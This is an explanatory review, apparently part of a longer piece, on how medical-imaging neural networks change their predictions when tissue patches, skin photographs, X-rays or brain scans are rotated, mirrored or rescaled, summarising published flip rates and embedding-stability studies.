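# Prediction instability of neural networks under rotation and scaling in histopathology and other medical imaging

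## Why should turning a medical image leave the diagnosis unchanged?

Histopathology is the study of diseased tissue under the microscope, and doctors rely on it to confirm most cancers. Many laboratories now scan their glass slides, and researchers train neural networks on the scans. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training gradually adjusts them until the program's output on a set of examples matches the known answers. These networks can mark tumour on a slide, grade it, or estimate how a patient will respond to a drug.

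A neural network's predictions are unstable when they change in response to image changes that have nothing to do with the disease. For example, a pathologist who turns a slide ninety degrees still sees the same tumour, but a network may score the rotated scan differently. Whether this is a fault depends on the image. For most tissue slides it is, because of how the slides are made.

### From tissue to a slide result

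Fresh tissue is soft and nearly colourless, so laboratories prepare it for the microscope in four steps, described in Southern Illinois University's *Tissue Preparation*. Technicians first fix the specimen, usually in buffered formaldehyde, to preserve its structure. They then replace its water with alcohol, then a solvent, then melted paraffin, which sets into a solid block. A slicing machine called a microtome cuts the block into sections about 5 micrometres thick, compared with about 100 for a sheet of paper (ARUP Laboratories, *Embedding and Orientation*). Finally, technicians stain the sections, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei purple, and eosin colours collagen and muscle pink.

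A scanner then records the whole slide at high magnification, producing a whole-slide image. *Comparison of Consecutive and Re-stained Sections for Image Registration in Histopathology* (Lotz, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) used scans of about 95,000 by 220,000 pixels, or some 21 billion pixels for an area of roughly 23 by 53 millimetres. Each pixel covered 0.24 microns of tissue. Pathology software gives magnification in microns per pixel (mpp), the width of tissue each pixel covers, so a smaller value means a closer view.

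Available computers usually cannot process such an image in one piece (Asif, Rajpoot and colleagues, 2023, *Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology*), so software cuts it into small squares called patches. Patch sizes vary. In *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology*, Veeling, Linmans and colleagues (2018) built a public collection of lymph node patches 96 pixels wide at about 0.97 mpp, or 93 micrometres. The patches in *Predicting Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Response in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Using Pre-Treatment Histopathologic Images* are 512 pixels wide at 0.25 mpp, or 128 micrometres, so they have more than five times as many pixels along each side but cover a square of tissue less than one and a half times as wide. The number of patches per slide varies even more. In *Interpretable artificial intelligence based determination of glioma IDH mutation status*, a study of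 brain tumours, it ranged from 85 to 37,919 and averaged about 10,100.

A patient needs one answer and not ten thousand, so something has to combine the patches. The dominant method, according to the review *Multimodal AI in high-grade serous ovarian cancer*, is multiple instance learning, which treats the slide as a bag of patches with a single label on the bag. The breast cancer study shows the usual sequence. A large pretrained network turns each patch into an embedding, here a list of 1,536 numbers. A second, much smaller network gives each patch an attention score, a weight for how much that patch should count. The slide's representation is then the weighted sum

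z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ,

where hᵢ is the embedding of patch i and aᵢ its weight. A final classifier reads z and predicts whether the tumour will disappear under chemotherapy. Training needs only the outcome for each slide, and no pathologist has to mark which patches mattered. The slide's answer therefore rests on thousands of separate readings, and every one of those patches lies at whatever angle the section took on the glass.

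### The networks that read the patches

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over every position of an image. An early filter might respond to a dark edge, and later filters combine these responses to detect nuclei and then arrangements of nuclei. Because the network applies the same filter everywhere, a nucleus that moves ten pixels to the right produces the same response ten pixels to the right. The standard design has no built-in equivalent for rotation, since a filter that matches a vertical edge matches a horizontal one poorly.

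A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the patch into small tiles, commonly 14 or 16 pixels wide, turns each tile into a vector, and lets all the vectors exchange information over many rounds. A patch 224 pixels wide with 14-pixel tiles gives 256 vectors, and vectors from opposite corners can influence each other in the first round. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Equi-ViT* that CNNs are good at local patterns but weak on wide context, which is the transformer's strength, and that standard transformers have no built-in way of handling rotations or reflections either.

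Most current work in the field starts from a pathology foundation model, usually a vision transformer trained on a very large number of patches without diagnostic labels. In a common form of this training, the network sees two altered copies of one patch (cropped, recoloured, perhaps rotated) and learns to give them matching outputs. Researchers then typically freeze the network and train a small classifier on its embeddings. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (Chen, Foit and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models, with 28 million to 1.1 billion parameters and 15 million to 2 billion training patches. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* reports that one of them, Virchow, was trained on about 1.5 million slides from 119,629 patients. Dozens of diagnostic tools can be built on a single foundation model, so any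 sensitivity to orientation in its embeddings can affect all of them.

### Why a tissue section has no "up"

A network can usefully learn that street photographs have sky at the top, but tissue has no comparable orientation. Lafarge, Bekkers and colleagues (2020), in *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, call the global orientation of a slide "strictly arbitrary" because the surgeon's cut through the organ follows no fixed direction relative to the microscopic structures, which can themselves run at any angle in three dimensions. A technician then transfers the slice to the glass, which adds further arbitrary variation in orientation.

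Software that lines up neighbouring sections cannot rely on their orientation, which holds no regular information. Elhaminia, Alsalemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Traditional to Deep Learning Approaches in Whole Slide Image Registration* that two sections from the same block may lie at unrelated angles, and that slides lack the bones and body contours that software uses to align X-rays or brain scans. Lotz and colleagues found slices upside down or turned in various ways and concluded that they could assume nothing about the starting position, so their program begins by trying 32 angles around the full circle and keeps whichever fits best.

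A tissue section can land on the slide with either face up, and no pathologist would change a diagnosis because the image is mirrored. Researchers therefore often work with eight versions of a square patch: its rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the mirror image of each. These are convenient because producing them only rearranges the pixels, whereas rotating by 30 degrees requires software to estimate new values between the original pixels.

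Turning a finished section changes no distance or colour in it, whereas cutting the block at a different angle produces a different picture. Southern Illinois University's *Skin Biopsy Specimen* shows two views, at the same magnification, of adjacent parts of one piece of skin. The epidermis, the outer layer, looks markedly thicker in one view only because the blade passed through it obliquely there. A network that responds differently to these two views is responding to a real, if misleading, difference in the image. If it responds differently to the same view after a quarter turn, no such difference justifies the change.

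### Invariance and equivariance

To state the requirement exactly, let x be an image, g a movement such as a quarter turn, gx the image after that movement, and f the network.

A network is invariant if its output stays the same:

f(gx) = f(x).

This is the right demand for a label. If f(x) is "tumour" for a patch, f(gx) should be "tumour" for the turned patch.

A network is equivariant if its output moves along with the input:

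f(gx) = g f(x).

A map of where the tumour lies should turn with the image, a property called equivariance. Suppose a network divides an image into four squares and marks the top-left one as tumour. After a quarter turn clockwise, the tumour is in the top right, so the network should mark that square instead. Veeling and colleagues also match equivariance to outlining tumour, and they match invariance, meaning an unchanged output, to classification. An equivariant map gives an invariant answer to whether the image contains tumour, because turning the map doesn't change whether any square is marked.

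Neither property makes a network accurate. A program that labels every patch benign is perfectly invariant but misses every tumour. Invariance does rule out one kind of error, called a flip, in which turning a patch changes the reported diagnosis. For example, a network that reports tumour when its predicted probability exceeds a decision threshold of 0.5 might score a patch at 0.55 upright and 0.45 after a quarter turn. The score falls by only 0.10, but the report changes from positive to negative. If the scores had been 0.95 and 0.85, the same drop would not have changed the report.

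An ordinary accuracy test can miss this instability because it shows the network each patch at only one angle. If the patch does contain tumour, the test records a correct answer or an error depending on how a technician laid the section down. This example is invented, but Veeling and colleagues saw "erratic fluctuations" in the predictions of CNNs trained on tissue images when they rotated or mirrored the input.

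### Images with a right way round

Unlike a histopathology slide, a chest X-ray has a standard orientation, with the heart's tip pointing to the patient's left. In about one birth in 10,000, according to *Flipping the Script*, the organs of the chest and abdomen are mirrored, which puts the heart on the right (dextrocardia). A normal chest X-ray can look like this condition when mirrored, so *Integrating Deep Learning in Cardiology* (2024) warns against mirrored training images. Conversely, *Dextrocardia With Situs Inversus in a COVID-19 Patient* reports that doctors commonly read X-rays of patients with mirrored organs as normal because they first view them reversed. For chest X-rays, f(gx) = f(x) is therefore the wrong requirement when g is a mirroring, because a network that satisfied it could not tell which side the heart is on.

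Left and right matter beyond the heart. *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* records that marking every X-ray with the patient's left or right is accepted practice worldwide. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* (Quinsten, Umutlu and colleagues, 2022) cites the case of a premature baby who died after doctors working from an unmarked X-ray opened the wrong side of the chest. The researchers trained a network to tell left knees from right, and it reached at least 99.8 per cent accuracy on images from two hospitals, apparently by relying mainly on the fibula, the thin outer bone of the lower leg. Mirroring one of those images changes the correct answer. The researchers also had to crop the markers out of the training images, because the network could otherwise have relied on them instead of the knee.

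Rotating an X-ray does less damage than mirroring it. An upside-down chest film still shows the same pneumonia, and anyone can use the ribs and heart to set it upright. A mirrored film can't be corrected this way because it looks like a plausible film of another patient. Hospitals produce few upside-down films, though, and developers train their models accordingly. The chest X-ray model in *RadPRISM* (2026) was trained on images rotated by at most 5 degrees either way, about what a slightly tilted patient would produce.

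The orientation of a skin biopsy image is less arbitrary than that of most other tissue, but less fixed than that of an X-ray. For most skin diseases the standard is a vertical section, which shows the epidermis, the dermis beneath it and the fat below that. *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology* (Llamas-Velasco, Rozas-Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) names hair loss as the main exception, because a transverse cut shows more follicles at once. LabCE's *Skin Embedding Techniques* tells technicians to set every piece with the epidermis facing the same direction, so that the pathologist misses no fragment. *Preparation of Skin Specimen Blocks and Slides* (BC's Agency for Pathology & Laboratory Medicine, 2019) says the knife should meet the soft fat first and the hard surface last, or it will score the section. The same instructions accept a random orientation for loose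 scrapings.

These habits make tissue easier to cut and slides easier to read. A melanoma is still a melanoma when the epidermis is at the bottom of the scan, and turning the whole image preserves the order of the layers, so the correct label stays the same. The convention does change how often each orientation appears. A network trained on one laboratory's skin slides may have very few training examples with the epidermis facing down, and could come to depend on a direction that has no bearing on the diagnosis.

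Scaling is a harder case than rotation because enlarging an image makes its nuclei look bigger, and nuclear size is part of the evidence for a diagnosis.

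## How much do tissue classifiers change their answers when the image is turned?

Researchers have published measurements of the simpler case, rotation, since 2018. Their results range from large swings in single predictions to a changed class for about 3% of patches. Networks improved over that time, but the studies also measured different things: the scores for a few chosen images, how far the embedding moved, or the share of a test set whose predicted class changed.

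### Convolutional networks, 2018 to 2021

Veeling and colleagues rotated one large region of a lymph node slide that contained tumour to 32 evenly spaced angles below 90 degrees and used a CNN to map the predicted tumour probability at each angle. They then turned the maps back to the starting position and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 32 predictions at every point. A perfectly equivariant network would have a standard deviation of zero everywhere.

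Some disagreement along the tumour's edge was unavoidable, because each point on the map covered a square about 31 micrometres wide and a turned grid divides the edge differently. Away from the edge, where the grid does not explain the variation, the standard CNN's predictions still varied more than those of a rotation-equivariant network of similar size. The evidence is visual and covers one region. Veeling and colleagues did not quantify the variation or count how many points crossed a decision threshold. They also trained both networks on only 12.5 per cent of the data, so the standard CNN would probably have been steadier with the full set.

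Two years later, Lafarge and colleagues trained small CNNs, with 35,000 to 90,000 adjustable weights, to find dividing cells in breast cancer, outline nuclei and recognise tumour in lymph node patches. Training included random quarter turns. They then rotated selected test patches in steps of 22.5 degrees, giving 16 orientations, and plotted the predictions as a curve around a centre point. Direction from the centre showed the image's angle, and distance showed the score. An ideal network would produce a full circle for a dividing cell.

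For some cells, the standard CNN's curve was far from a circle. Its predictions varied most for asymmetric shapes, such as cells in telophase, the late stage of division in which the two sets of chromosomes have moved apart and the cell has a clear long axis. Pathologists count dividing cells when they grade breast cancer, so a cell that the network detects at one angle but not at another can change the count.

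Lafarge and colleagues selected the patches they showed and did not report how common such swings in prediction were across the test set. Twelve of the 16 orientations also required software to estimate new pixel values, which slightly blurs the image, so rotation was not the only change.

Both studies used small research networks. *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021) tested a network closer to a clinical tool, a CNN for prostate cancer that had been more than 98 per cent accurate on outside data. It sorts patches about 150 micrometres wide into tumour, benign gland and other benign tissue. The researchers assembled six test sets of 120,000 patches each from four institutions, using only patches that the network classified correctly. They then altered every patch in twelve ways, including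 mirroring and random rotation, and ran the network again. Any error on an altered patch therefore meant that the network had changed its answer.

The network's F1 score, which falls when it misses tumours or raises false alarms, started at 1.0 and stayed above 0.98 after mirroring and above 0.976 after random rotation. If the errors were evenly split, a score of 0.976 would mean about 1,200 misses among 50,000 tumour patches and 1,200 false alarms among 50,000 benign gland patches. Other alterations did more harm. A synthetic thread lying across the tissue lowered the score to 0.92, and a degree of blur that pathologists still find tolerable made the network miss 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches.

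The real flip rate is probably higher than the rotation result implies, because the test sets excluded every patch the network initially misclassified, and those patches likely include many of the uncertain ones.

The errors also clustered where benign tissue resembled cancer. Three of the six sets were scans of the same slides on three different machines. Their benign patches lay beside tumours and often contained precancerous changes. The network's average tumour probability for benign glands was 0.032 to 0.045 in these sets, against 0.023 in one of the others, and a patch that scores closer to the threshold needs a smaller change in score to cross it. These three sets lost slightly more accuracy under rotation and mirroring, and had up to four times as many false positives.

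### How far the embeddings of foundation models move

A pathology foundation model outputs an embedding rather than a diagnosis, so researchers began to measure how far the embedding moves when the patch is rotated. *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2023) compared two vision transformers of the same design. One, Lunit-DINO, was trained on pathology images and rewarded for matching outputs on rotated and mirrored copies. The other was trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers took patches from a collection of 100,000 colorectal images and, for each model, calculated the cosine distance between the embeddings before and after each of 26 alterations. This distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

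Quarter turns and mirroring barely moved Lunit-DINO's embeddings. They moved the photograph-trained model's embeddings much more, and vertical flips had a larger effect than horizontal ones, as one would expect from training on pictures that are rarely upside down. Rotating patches by random angles, however, caused large shifts in both models' embeddings, often from one tissue type's cluster to another's. For Lunit-DINO, only perspective distortion caused a larger shift.

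Wölflein and colleagues suspected that black corners were affecting the results. Rotating a square patch inside a square frame leaves empty corners, which the software fills with black. The team repeated the test with a 1.5-fold zoom, which keeps only the central part of the patch. The side of this central square was 0.67 of the original, below the limit of 1/√2 (about 0.71) that keeps black out at every angle. Lunit-DINO's embeddings then barely moved, while those of the model trained on photographs still moved a long way. Most of Lunit-DINO's apparent sensitivity to angles other than multiples of 90° had come from the black corners, which a scanned slide would not contain.

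Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, extended the comparison to twelve pathology foundation models. They cut patches 256 pixels wide from 363 kidney cancer slides and turned them through the full circle in steps of 15 degrees. One of their two measures was the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each patch, take the ten patches whose embeddings lie closest to its own when none of the images is turned, and call this set A. Then turn all the images by the same angle, find the ten closest again, and call this set B. The measure is

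overlap = average over all patches of |A ∩ B| / 10,

where |A ∩ B| is the number of patches in both sets. A perfectly invariant model would score 1. PathDino came closest at 0.85, so on average eight or nine of a patch's ten neighbours were the same after the turn. Virchow scored lowest at 0.53 and kept about five.

The models ranked differently on the second measure, cosine distance. Hibou-L was the most stable at 0.016 and Phikon-v2 the least at 0.145. On both measures, models trained with rotation augmentation were significantly more stable as a group. The twelve models also differ in size, training data and method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of augmentation.

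Predictions were least stable at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. Elphick and colleagues think the likely reason is small differences in the corners of the patches. A square turned 45 degrees about its centre overlaps 83 per cent of its original area, so about a sixth of the image content changes at these angles, compared with a tenth at 15 degrees and none at 90 degrees. This fits the cropping experiment by Wölflein and colleagues, and it means that different pixels at the edge cause part of the measured instability.

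None of these figures measures how often a diagnosis changes. A classifier built on an embedding depends on some combinations of the embedding's numbers and barely on others, so rotating the image can change the embedding a lot without changing the prediction, but even a small change can flip the prediction for a patch near the decision threshold.

### Counting changed answers

Two studies from 2026 added classifiers to the foundation models and tested the predictions. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) froze twelve pathology foundation models and two older CNNs and trained a single-layer classifier on each for four tumour detection tasks. They altered the test patches in eleven ways and, for each alteration, used a program to search within a set limit for the version that harmed the predictions most. Their index is essentially the AUC averaged over a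 series of widening limits, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Rotation, cropping, zooming and blurring had the least effect, leaving the index at about 0.8 to 1.0. Changes in stain colour reduced it to about 0.6 to 0.75, and pixel noise, brightness changes and file compression reduced it to about 0.4 to 0.6.

This is evidence that rotation is one of the lesser hazards for current models, though the comparison with noise was uneven. The search for damaging noise used the network's gradients, which point to the most harmful change, while the search over rotations used random trials, a weaker method that finds less harmful cases. That cannot explain the whole gap, because compression was also tested with random trials and did far more damage than rotation.

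Predictions can also flip without changing the AUC, which depends only on how patches rank against one another. If turning the image lowered every patch's score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but with a threshold of 0.5, every patch that had scored between 0.5 and 0.6 would change from tumour to benign.

Chen and colleagues counted the changes themselves in their study of nine foundation models, and added six general-purpose networks whose training images were ordinary photographs. They trained a linear classifier on each model's embeddings and ran it on the eight turned and mirrored versions of every test patch. They then checked whether the answer for the original view matched the answer after averaging all eight. It did for 97.0 per cent of patches with the foundation models and 91.2 per cent with the general-purpose networks. The gap between the two groups was widest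 on the task with the most classes:

| Patch collection | Task | Unchanged answers, foundation models | Unchanged answers, general-purpose networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA-UT | 31 tissue classes from many organs | 95.6% | 83.0% |
| NCT-CRC-HE-100K, colours standardised | 9 colorectal tissue classes | 98.7% | 96.2% |
| NCT-CRC-HE-NoNorm, colours as scanned | 9 colorectal tissue classes | 97.2% | 93.1% |
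| MHIST | harmless or precancerous polyp | 96.5% | 92.7% |

On the polyp task, using eight views instead of one changed the choice between harmless and precancerous for about 34 of the 977 test patches (3.5 per cent). Across all models, averaging the views corrected 1.6 answers for every one it spoiled. Balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) rose by 0.30 percentage points for the foundation models and 1.28 points for the general-purpose networks. Colour mattered much more, as the foundation models were about 7 points less accurate on colorectal patches with unstandardised colours.

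Agreement with the average is a lenient test, because the original view is one of the eight that go into it. One or two of the other views can give a different answer without changing the result. Chen and colleagues also measured how close each patch came to a change. A linear classifier divides the space of embeddings into regions, one per class. Let m be the distance from the original view's embedding to the boundary between its two most likely classes, and let s be the standard deviation of the eight embeddings in the direction that crosses that boundary. Their ratio is

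r = m / s.

When r is between −1 and 1, the boundary is within one standard deviation of the original view, so some of the eight views may well fall on the other side. On the 31-class task, r was in this range for 9.9 per cent of patches with the foundation models and 33.9 per cent with the general-purpose networks.

The ratio predicted very well which patches would flip (AUC 0.954), while the similarity of the eight embeddings predicted it barely better than chance (0.568). The eight embeddings were about as similar to one another in the foundation models (average cosine similarity 0.953) as in the general-purpose networks (0.942). Foundation models flip less often because their embeddings separate the classes more widely, so a shift of the same size is less likely to reach a class boundary.

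This seems to conflict with the result of Wölflein and colleagues, who found that a photograph-trained model's embeddings moved much more than Lunit-DINO's under the same quarter turns. They compared one model of each kind, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged over nine and six, and the twelve-model comparison by Elphick and colleagues suggests that pathology models vary a great deal among themselves. Raw similarity also ignores how far apart a model usually places different patches. Wölflein and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs place patches of all tissue types close together. The same small movement therefore takes a patch further towards another class in these networks.

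An embedding score can be a poor guide to a model's predictions. Virchow had the lowest neighbour overlap of the twelve models Elphick and colleagues tested, yet its average gain from test-time averaging in the four tasks was about 0.31 points, almost exactly the average for foundation models. The comparison is imperfect because one study used angles all around the circle and the other used only right angles.

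### From patches to slides

A few changed answers among a slide's thousands of patches may not matter for the slide-level prediction. Chen and colleagues trained attention-based slide-level models on lymph node slides, using embeddings from six networks, and then averaged each patch's eight embeddings at test time. Averaging changed the slide-level AUC by no more than about 0.003 in either direction, even for the photograph-trained networks that had gained most at patch level. On prostate biopsies, agreement with the reference grades (quadratic-weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.901 with averaging and 0.905 without.

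In UNI, the one model examined more closely, only about 0.1 per cent of patches would have flipped. These were among the tenth of patches that the slide-level model weighted most heavily, but there were too few to shift the result.

Wölflein and colleagues trained slide-level models for nine tasks, such as predicting gene mutations, with and without randomly turned and mirrored patches. Turning and mirroring did not consistently improve accuracy for any of the 14 networks that supplied the embeddings. Because the test slides were not turned, this result gives little evidence about how stable the predictions are under rotation.

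Neither study counted slides whose result changed. The AUC can stay constant while individual slides cross the threshold, just as it can when individual patches do. Chen and colleagues also rotated each patch in place. If a technician had laid the section on the glass at another angle, the patch grid would have cut the tissue along different lines, and the patches would have had different contents. The slide result is steady only when many patches outweigh the few that flip, so a slide whose only tumour is a tiny cluster of cells may be the most likely to change.

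### What separates the small CNNs from today's models

The CNNs tested in 2018 and 2020 had between 35,000 and about 130,000 weights, while the smallest of the nine foundation models has 28 million. Foundation models are also trained on millions or billions of patches, while Lafarge and colleagues trained their dividing-cell network on eight breast cancer cases with 458 dividing cells.

Yajnik and colleagues found that larger models were more robust to all their alterations together, but only up to roughly 300 to 600 million weights. In Chen and colleagues' flip counts, the smallest foundation model, CTransPath, had the lowest agreement, at 91.8 per cent on the 31-class task. Two of the larger models, Virchow-v2 and H-Optimus-1, each averaged more than 98 per cent across the four tasks. Virchow-v2, with 632 million weights, did well in both studies.

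Training on tissue matters too. The general-purpose networks in the flip counts have 12 to 89 million weights, far more than the early CNNs, but they still changed their answer for about one patch in six on the 31-class task.

The tests also became easier. The early studies used intermediate angles, though Lafarge and colleagues showed selected examples. The 97 per cent figure comes from complete test sets but covers only right-angle turns and mirroring, whereas a real section can lie at any angle. None of these studies counted how often a foundation model's predicted class changes at 30 or 45 degrees. The nearest evidence is the cropping experiment by Wölflein and colleagues, in which Lunit-DINO's embeddings changed little at random angles, but it tested only one pathology model and did not examine diagnoses.

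## Does the same happen with skin photographs, X-rays and brain scans?

Skin photographs show the same instability, and their published flip rates are higher than those for tissue. Like a tissue patch, a photograph of a mole has no correct way up, because the patient may be in any position and the doctor may hold the camera at any angle. The result should therefore stay the same when the image is rotated. X-rays and brain scans do have a standard orientation. If a chest film reaches the network on its side, there has usually been an error, and the useful response is to detect it and set the film upright. The network still has to cope with small tilts, because patients rarely lie perfectly straight.

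### Photographs of moles

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained CNNs to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. They compared their main model with dermatologists on three sets of photographs. In earlier work, about 150 German dermatologists had judged each of two sets. The third set showed 101 lesions from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, and 14 American dermatologists judged it. The model did at least as well as the average dermatologist.

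To turn the model's probabilities into decisions, the researchers set the threshold at the point where the model caught the same share of melanomas as the dermatologists. The threshold was 20.9 per cent for the veterans' set and 31.0 per cent for one of the German sets. They then rotated and mirrored the test photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. A lesion counted as unstable if at least one altered copy fell on the other side of the threshold from the original. Between 6.5 and 22 per cent of lesions were unstable, depending on the dataset. In the veterans' set, 16 of 101 were unstable. In one case, rotating the photograph of a melanoma pushed its score below the threshold, so the model classified it as a harmless mole.

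Young and colleagues were surprised that training on the same kinds of alteration had not prevented the flips. They suspect this is because training can include only a sample of the infinitely many possible angles.

The predicted probability typically changed very little, with a median change of 0.014. This is compatible with many flips, because flips come mostly from the larger changes. The interquartile range was 0.035, which puts the upper quartile between 0.035 and 0.049, so at least a quarter of the changes were 0.035 or more.

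The size of a change also depends on where the lesion starts. A two-class network usually computes a score s, which can take any value, and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

This curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If turning a photograph raises s by 0.5, a mole at 1 per cent moves to 1.6 per cent and stays well below the threshold of 20.9 per cent, but a mole at 15 per cent moves to 22.5 per cent and crosses it. If a model places most lesions near 0 or 1, the median change will be tiny even though the predictions for doubtful lesions change a lot.

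Finally, each lesion's classification had many chances to flip. If ten altered copies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, about 18 per cent of lesions would cross it at least once. In practice the chances are not independent, because lesions that flipped under one alteration often flipped under several, so the total grows more slowly than this, though it still grows with every copy tested.

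These figures are not comparable with the 3 per cent of changed answers that Chen and colleagues found for tissue patches, because they used a more lenient test. They compared the original answer with an average of eight views, while Young and colleagues counted an image as changed if any one of its many altered copies crossed the threshold. The skin figures also pool rotation, mirroring, brightness and contrast, so the share that rotation alone would flip cannot be higher and may be much lower.

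Clinics often photograph a lesion several times in one visit, from different angles and with or without a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument held against the skin). These repeat photographs can be used to test a model's stability without artificial alterations. In the veterans' set, 79 lesions had more than one photograph, and the model gave mixed answers for 24 of them (30 per cent), nearly twice the share that flipped under the simulated changes. Retaking a photograph changes the angle, lighting, focus and framing all at once, so the result cannot be attributed to rotation. It does show that the simulated alterations, applied one at a time, understated how much the model's answers varied in practice.

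Test-time averaging did not raise the model's AUC. This is weak evidence that averaging fails to prevent flips, because averaging could keep unstable scores on one side of the threshold while leaving the AUC almost unchanged.

### Photographs from different distances

Doctors also photograph skin from different distances. *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*, by Chiou, Omiye and colleagues, shows how this affects existing diagnostic models. The dataset covers 1,290 lesions on 796 patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic. Staff photographed lesions with phones and tablets from 15 and 30 centimetres, and again through a dermatoscope. The team then ran the models on the biopsied lesions, with about 1,050 images at each distance.

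One of them, DeepDerm, sorts lesions into malignant, benign and non-neoplastic, a group that includes inflammation. It recognised 17 per cent of the malignant lesions at 30 centimetres, 30 per cent at 15 centimetres and 37 per cent through the dermatoscope. The dermatologists who ordered the biopsies had recognised 78 per cent. A second model, ModelDerm, also found cancers more often at the shorter distance. DeepDerm most often mistook cancers for non-neoplastic conditions, and it gave that answer less often when the camera was closer.

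Chiou and colleagues reported accuracy for whole groups and did not count the lesions whose result changed, but the gap between the two distances sets a minimum. Since nearly the same lesions appear at both distances, at least about 13 in every 100 malignant ones must have been classified as malignant at one distance but not the other, and more if lesions changed in both directions. Not all of this is due to size, because a photograph from twice the distance shows the lesion at half the width but also records less detail and includes more of the surrounding skin.

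### Scans with a correct way up

Where a standard orientation exists, developers can enforce it so that the network does not need to handle others. *Mam-Incept-Net* (2025), for example, uses a short program to make all mammograms face the same way before they reach the network. The program adds up the brightness on each side of the image to find which side the breast is on, and mirrors the image if the breast is on the right.

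Mirroring is not always harmless, even for paired organs. *Asymmetry between right and left optical coherence tomography images* (2022) compared mirrored cross-sectional scans of left retinas with real scans of right retinas. Three CNNs could tell the two apart with 88 to 93 per cent accuracy, so the left and right eyes are not exact mirror images. A network trained on mirrored scans therefore learns from slightly unrealistic anatomy. The result also suggests that software could flag accidentally mirrored scans, although it would be wrong about one time in ten.

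Brain scans fall between these cases. The review *Data Augmentation for Brain-Tumor Segmentation* (2019) points out that the top and bottom of a brain image are not interchangeable, but the two hemispheres are nearly symmetrical. Training on mirrored images can therefore teach a network to expect tumours on either side, which is useful when most tumours in the training set are on the left. Upside-down images do not help in this way, because correctly handled scans are never upside down.

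Tests of X-ray networks have concentrated on changes that happen in ordinary use. Islam, Li and Glocker (2023), in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, tested two CNNs and two transformers on chest X-rays and skin lesions. They varied brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (which lightens or darkens the mid-tones), but not orientation. In most cases the AUC hardly changed, but at a fixed threshold, the shares of sick patients correctly flagged and healthy patients wrongly flagged shifted, often together.

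A model's AUC can therefore stay steady on X-rays while its predictions for individual images change, as with rotated tissue patches. These tests do not show how often tilting a chest X-ray changes the prediction.

The transformers in this study gave much more stable predictions than the CNNs on both skin photographs and X-rays. Part of this advantage came from pretraining on ordinary photographs, and the vision transformer became much less stable when the researchers trained it from scratch. Young and colleagues' skin models were CNNs that had also been pretrained on photographs, so pretraining alone does not guarantee stable predictions.

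### What happens when a brain map is turned

Two studies rotated brain data much further than any patient would tilt in a scanner. Seong, Pae and Park (2018), in *Geometric Convolutional Neural Network for Analyzing Surface-Based Neuroimaging Data*, used maps of cortical thickness, the depth of the brain's folded outer layer. Their networks predicted whether a person was male or female, rather than diagnosing disease. The maps came from 733 healthy young adults, 63 of whom formed the test set.

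Software first inflates the folded surface of each brain hemisphere into a sphere. An ordinary CNN cannot take a sphere as input, so the researchers gave it a flat map laid out by latitude and longitude. They also built a network that moves its filters directly over the sphere. They then rotated the sphere by 45 or 90 degrees and retrained only the last few layers of both networks on the rotated data.

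The flat-map CNN's accuracy fell from about 83 per cent to 69.6 per cent after the 45-degree turn and 48.7 per cent after the 90-degree turn, which is no better than guessing. The surface network's accuracy stayed at 81.3 and 81.8 per cent. The difference arises because the flat map stretches regions near the poles, as a world map does. When the sphere turns, a region can move from the equator to a pole. Its local pattern on the sphere stays the same, but its shape on the map changes, and filters that had learned the old shape no longer respond to it.

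Seong and colleagues chose a surface network that started at 82.9 per cent to match the flat-map CNN, although their ten surface networks averaged 87.1 per cent. They designed the experiment to test whether the lower layers could be reused for other tasks. A real study would not contain a map turned by 90 degrees, because standard software aligns all the brains before the network processes them.

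Liu, Lauze and colleagues (2025), in *SE(3) group convolutional neural networks and a study on group convolutions*, used diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue in many directions at each point of the brain. Their networks read small cubes of the scan and labelled the centre of each as fluid, white matter, grey matter or subcortical tissue. They trained each network on one scan and tested it on 50 others, then rotated every test cube by random multiples of 90 degrees and tested again.

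| Study | Network | Accuracy, usual position | Accuracy, turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seong and colleagues, sphere turned 90° | CNN reading a flat map | 83% | 49% |
| | Network on the sphere | 83% | 82% |
| Liu and colleagues, random quarter turns | Ordinary CNN | 85% | 47% |
| | Same CNN, trained on turned cubes | 81% | 81% |
| | Rotation-equivariant network | 88% | 84% |

Training on rotated cubes made the ordinary CNN stable but lowered its score on scans in the usual position by four points. The equivariant network did better in both respects with about 60,000 weights, while the CNN had more than 970,000. Liu and colleagues note that this test favours augmentation, because the training and test cubes went through the same set of quarter turns.

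Alignment software had processed all the scans, so the change that cut the ordinary CNN's accuracy by almost half never appeared in that dataset. The result mainly matters to a hospital if the alignment step fails without anyone noticing, because the network would then go on labelling tissue with little more than half its usual accuracy.

### Models that answer questions about scans

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and write an answer. Many are general-purpose products rather than radiology tools, and people can give them a scan in any position.

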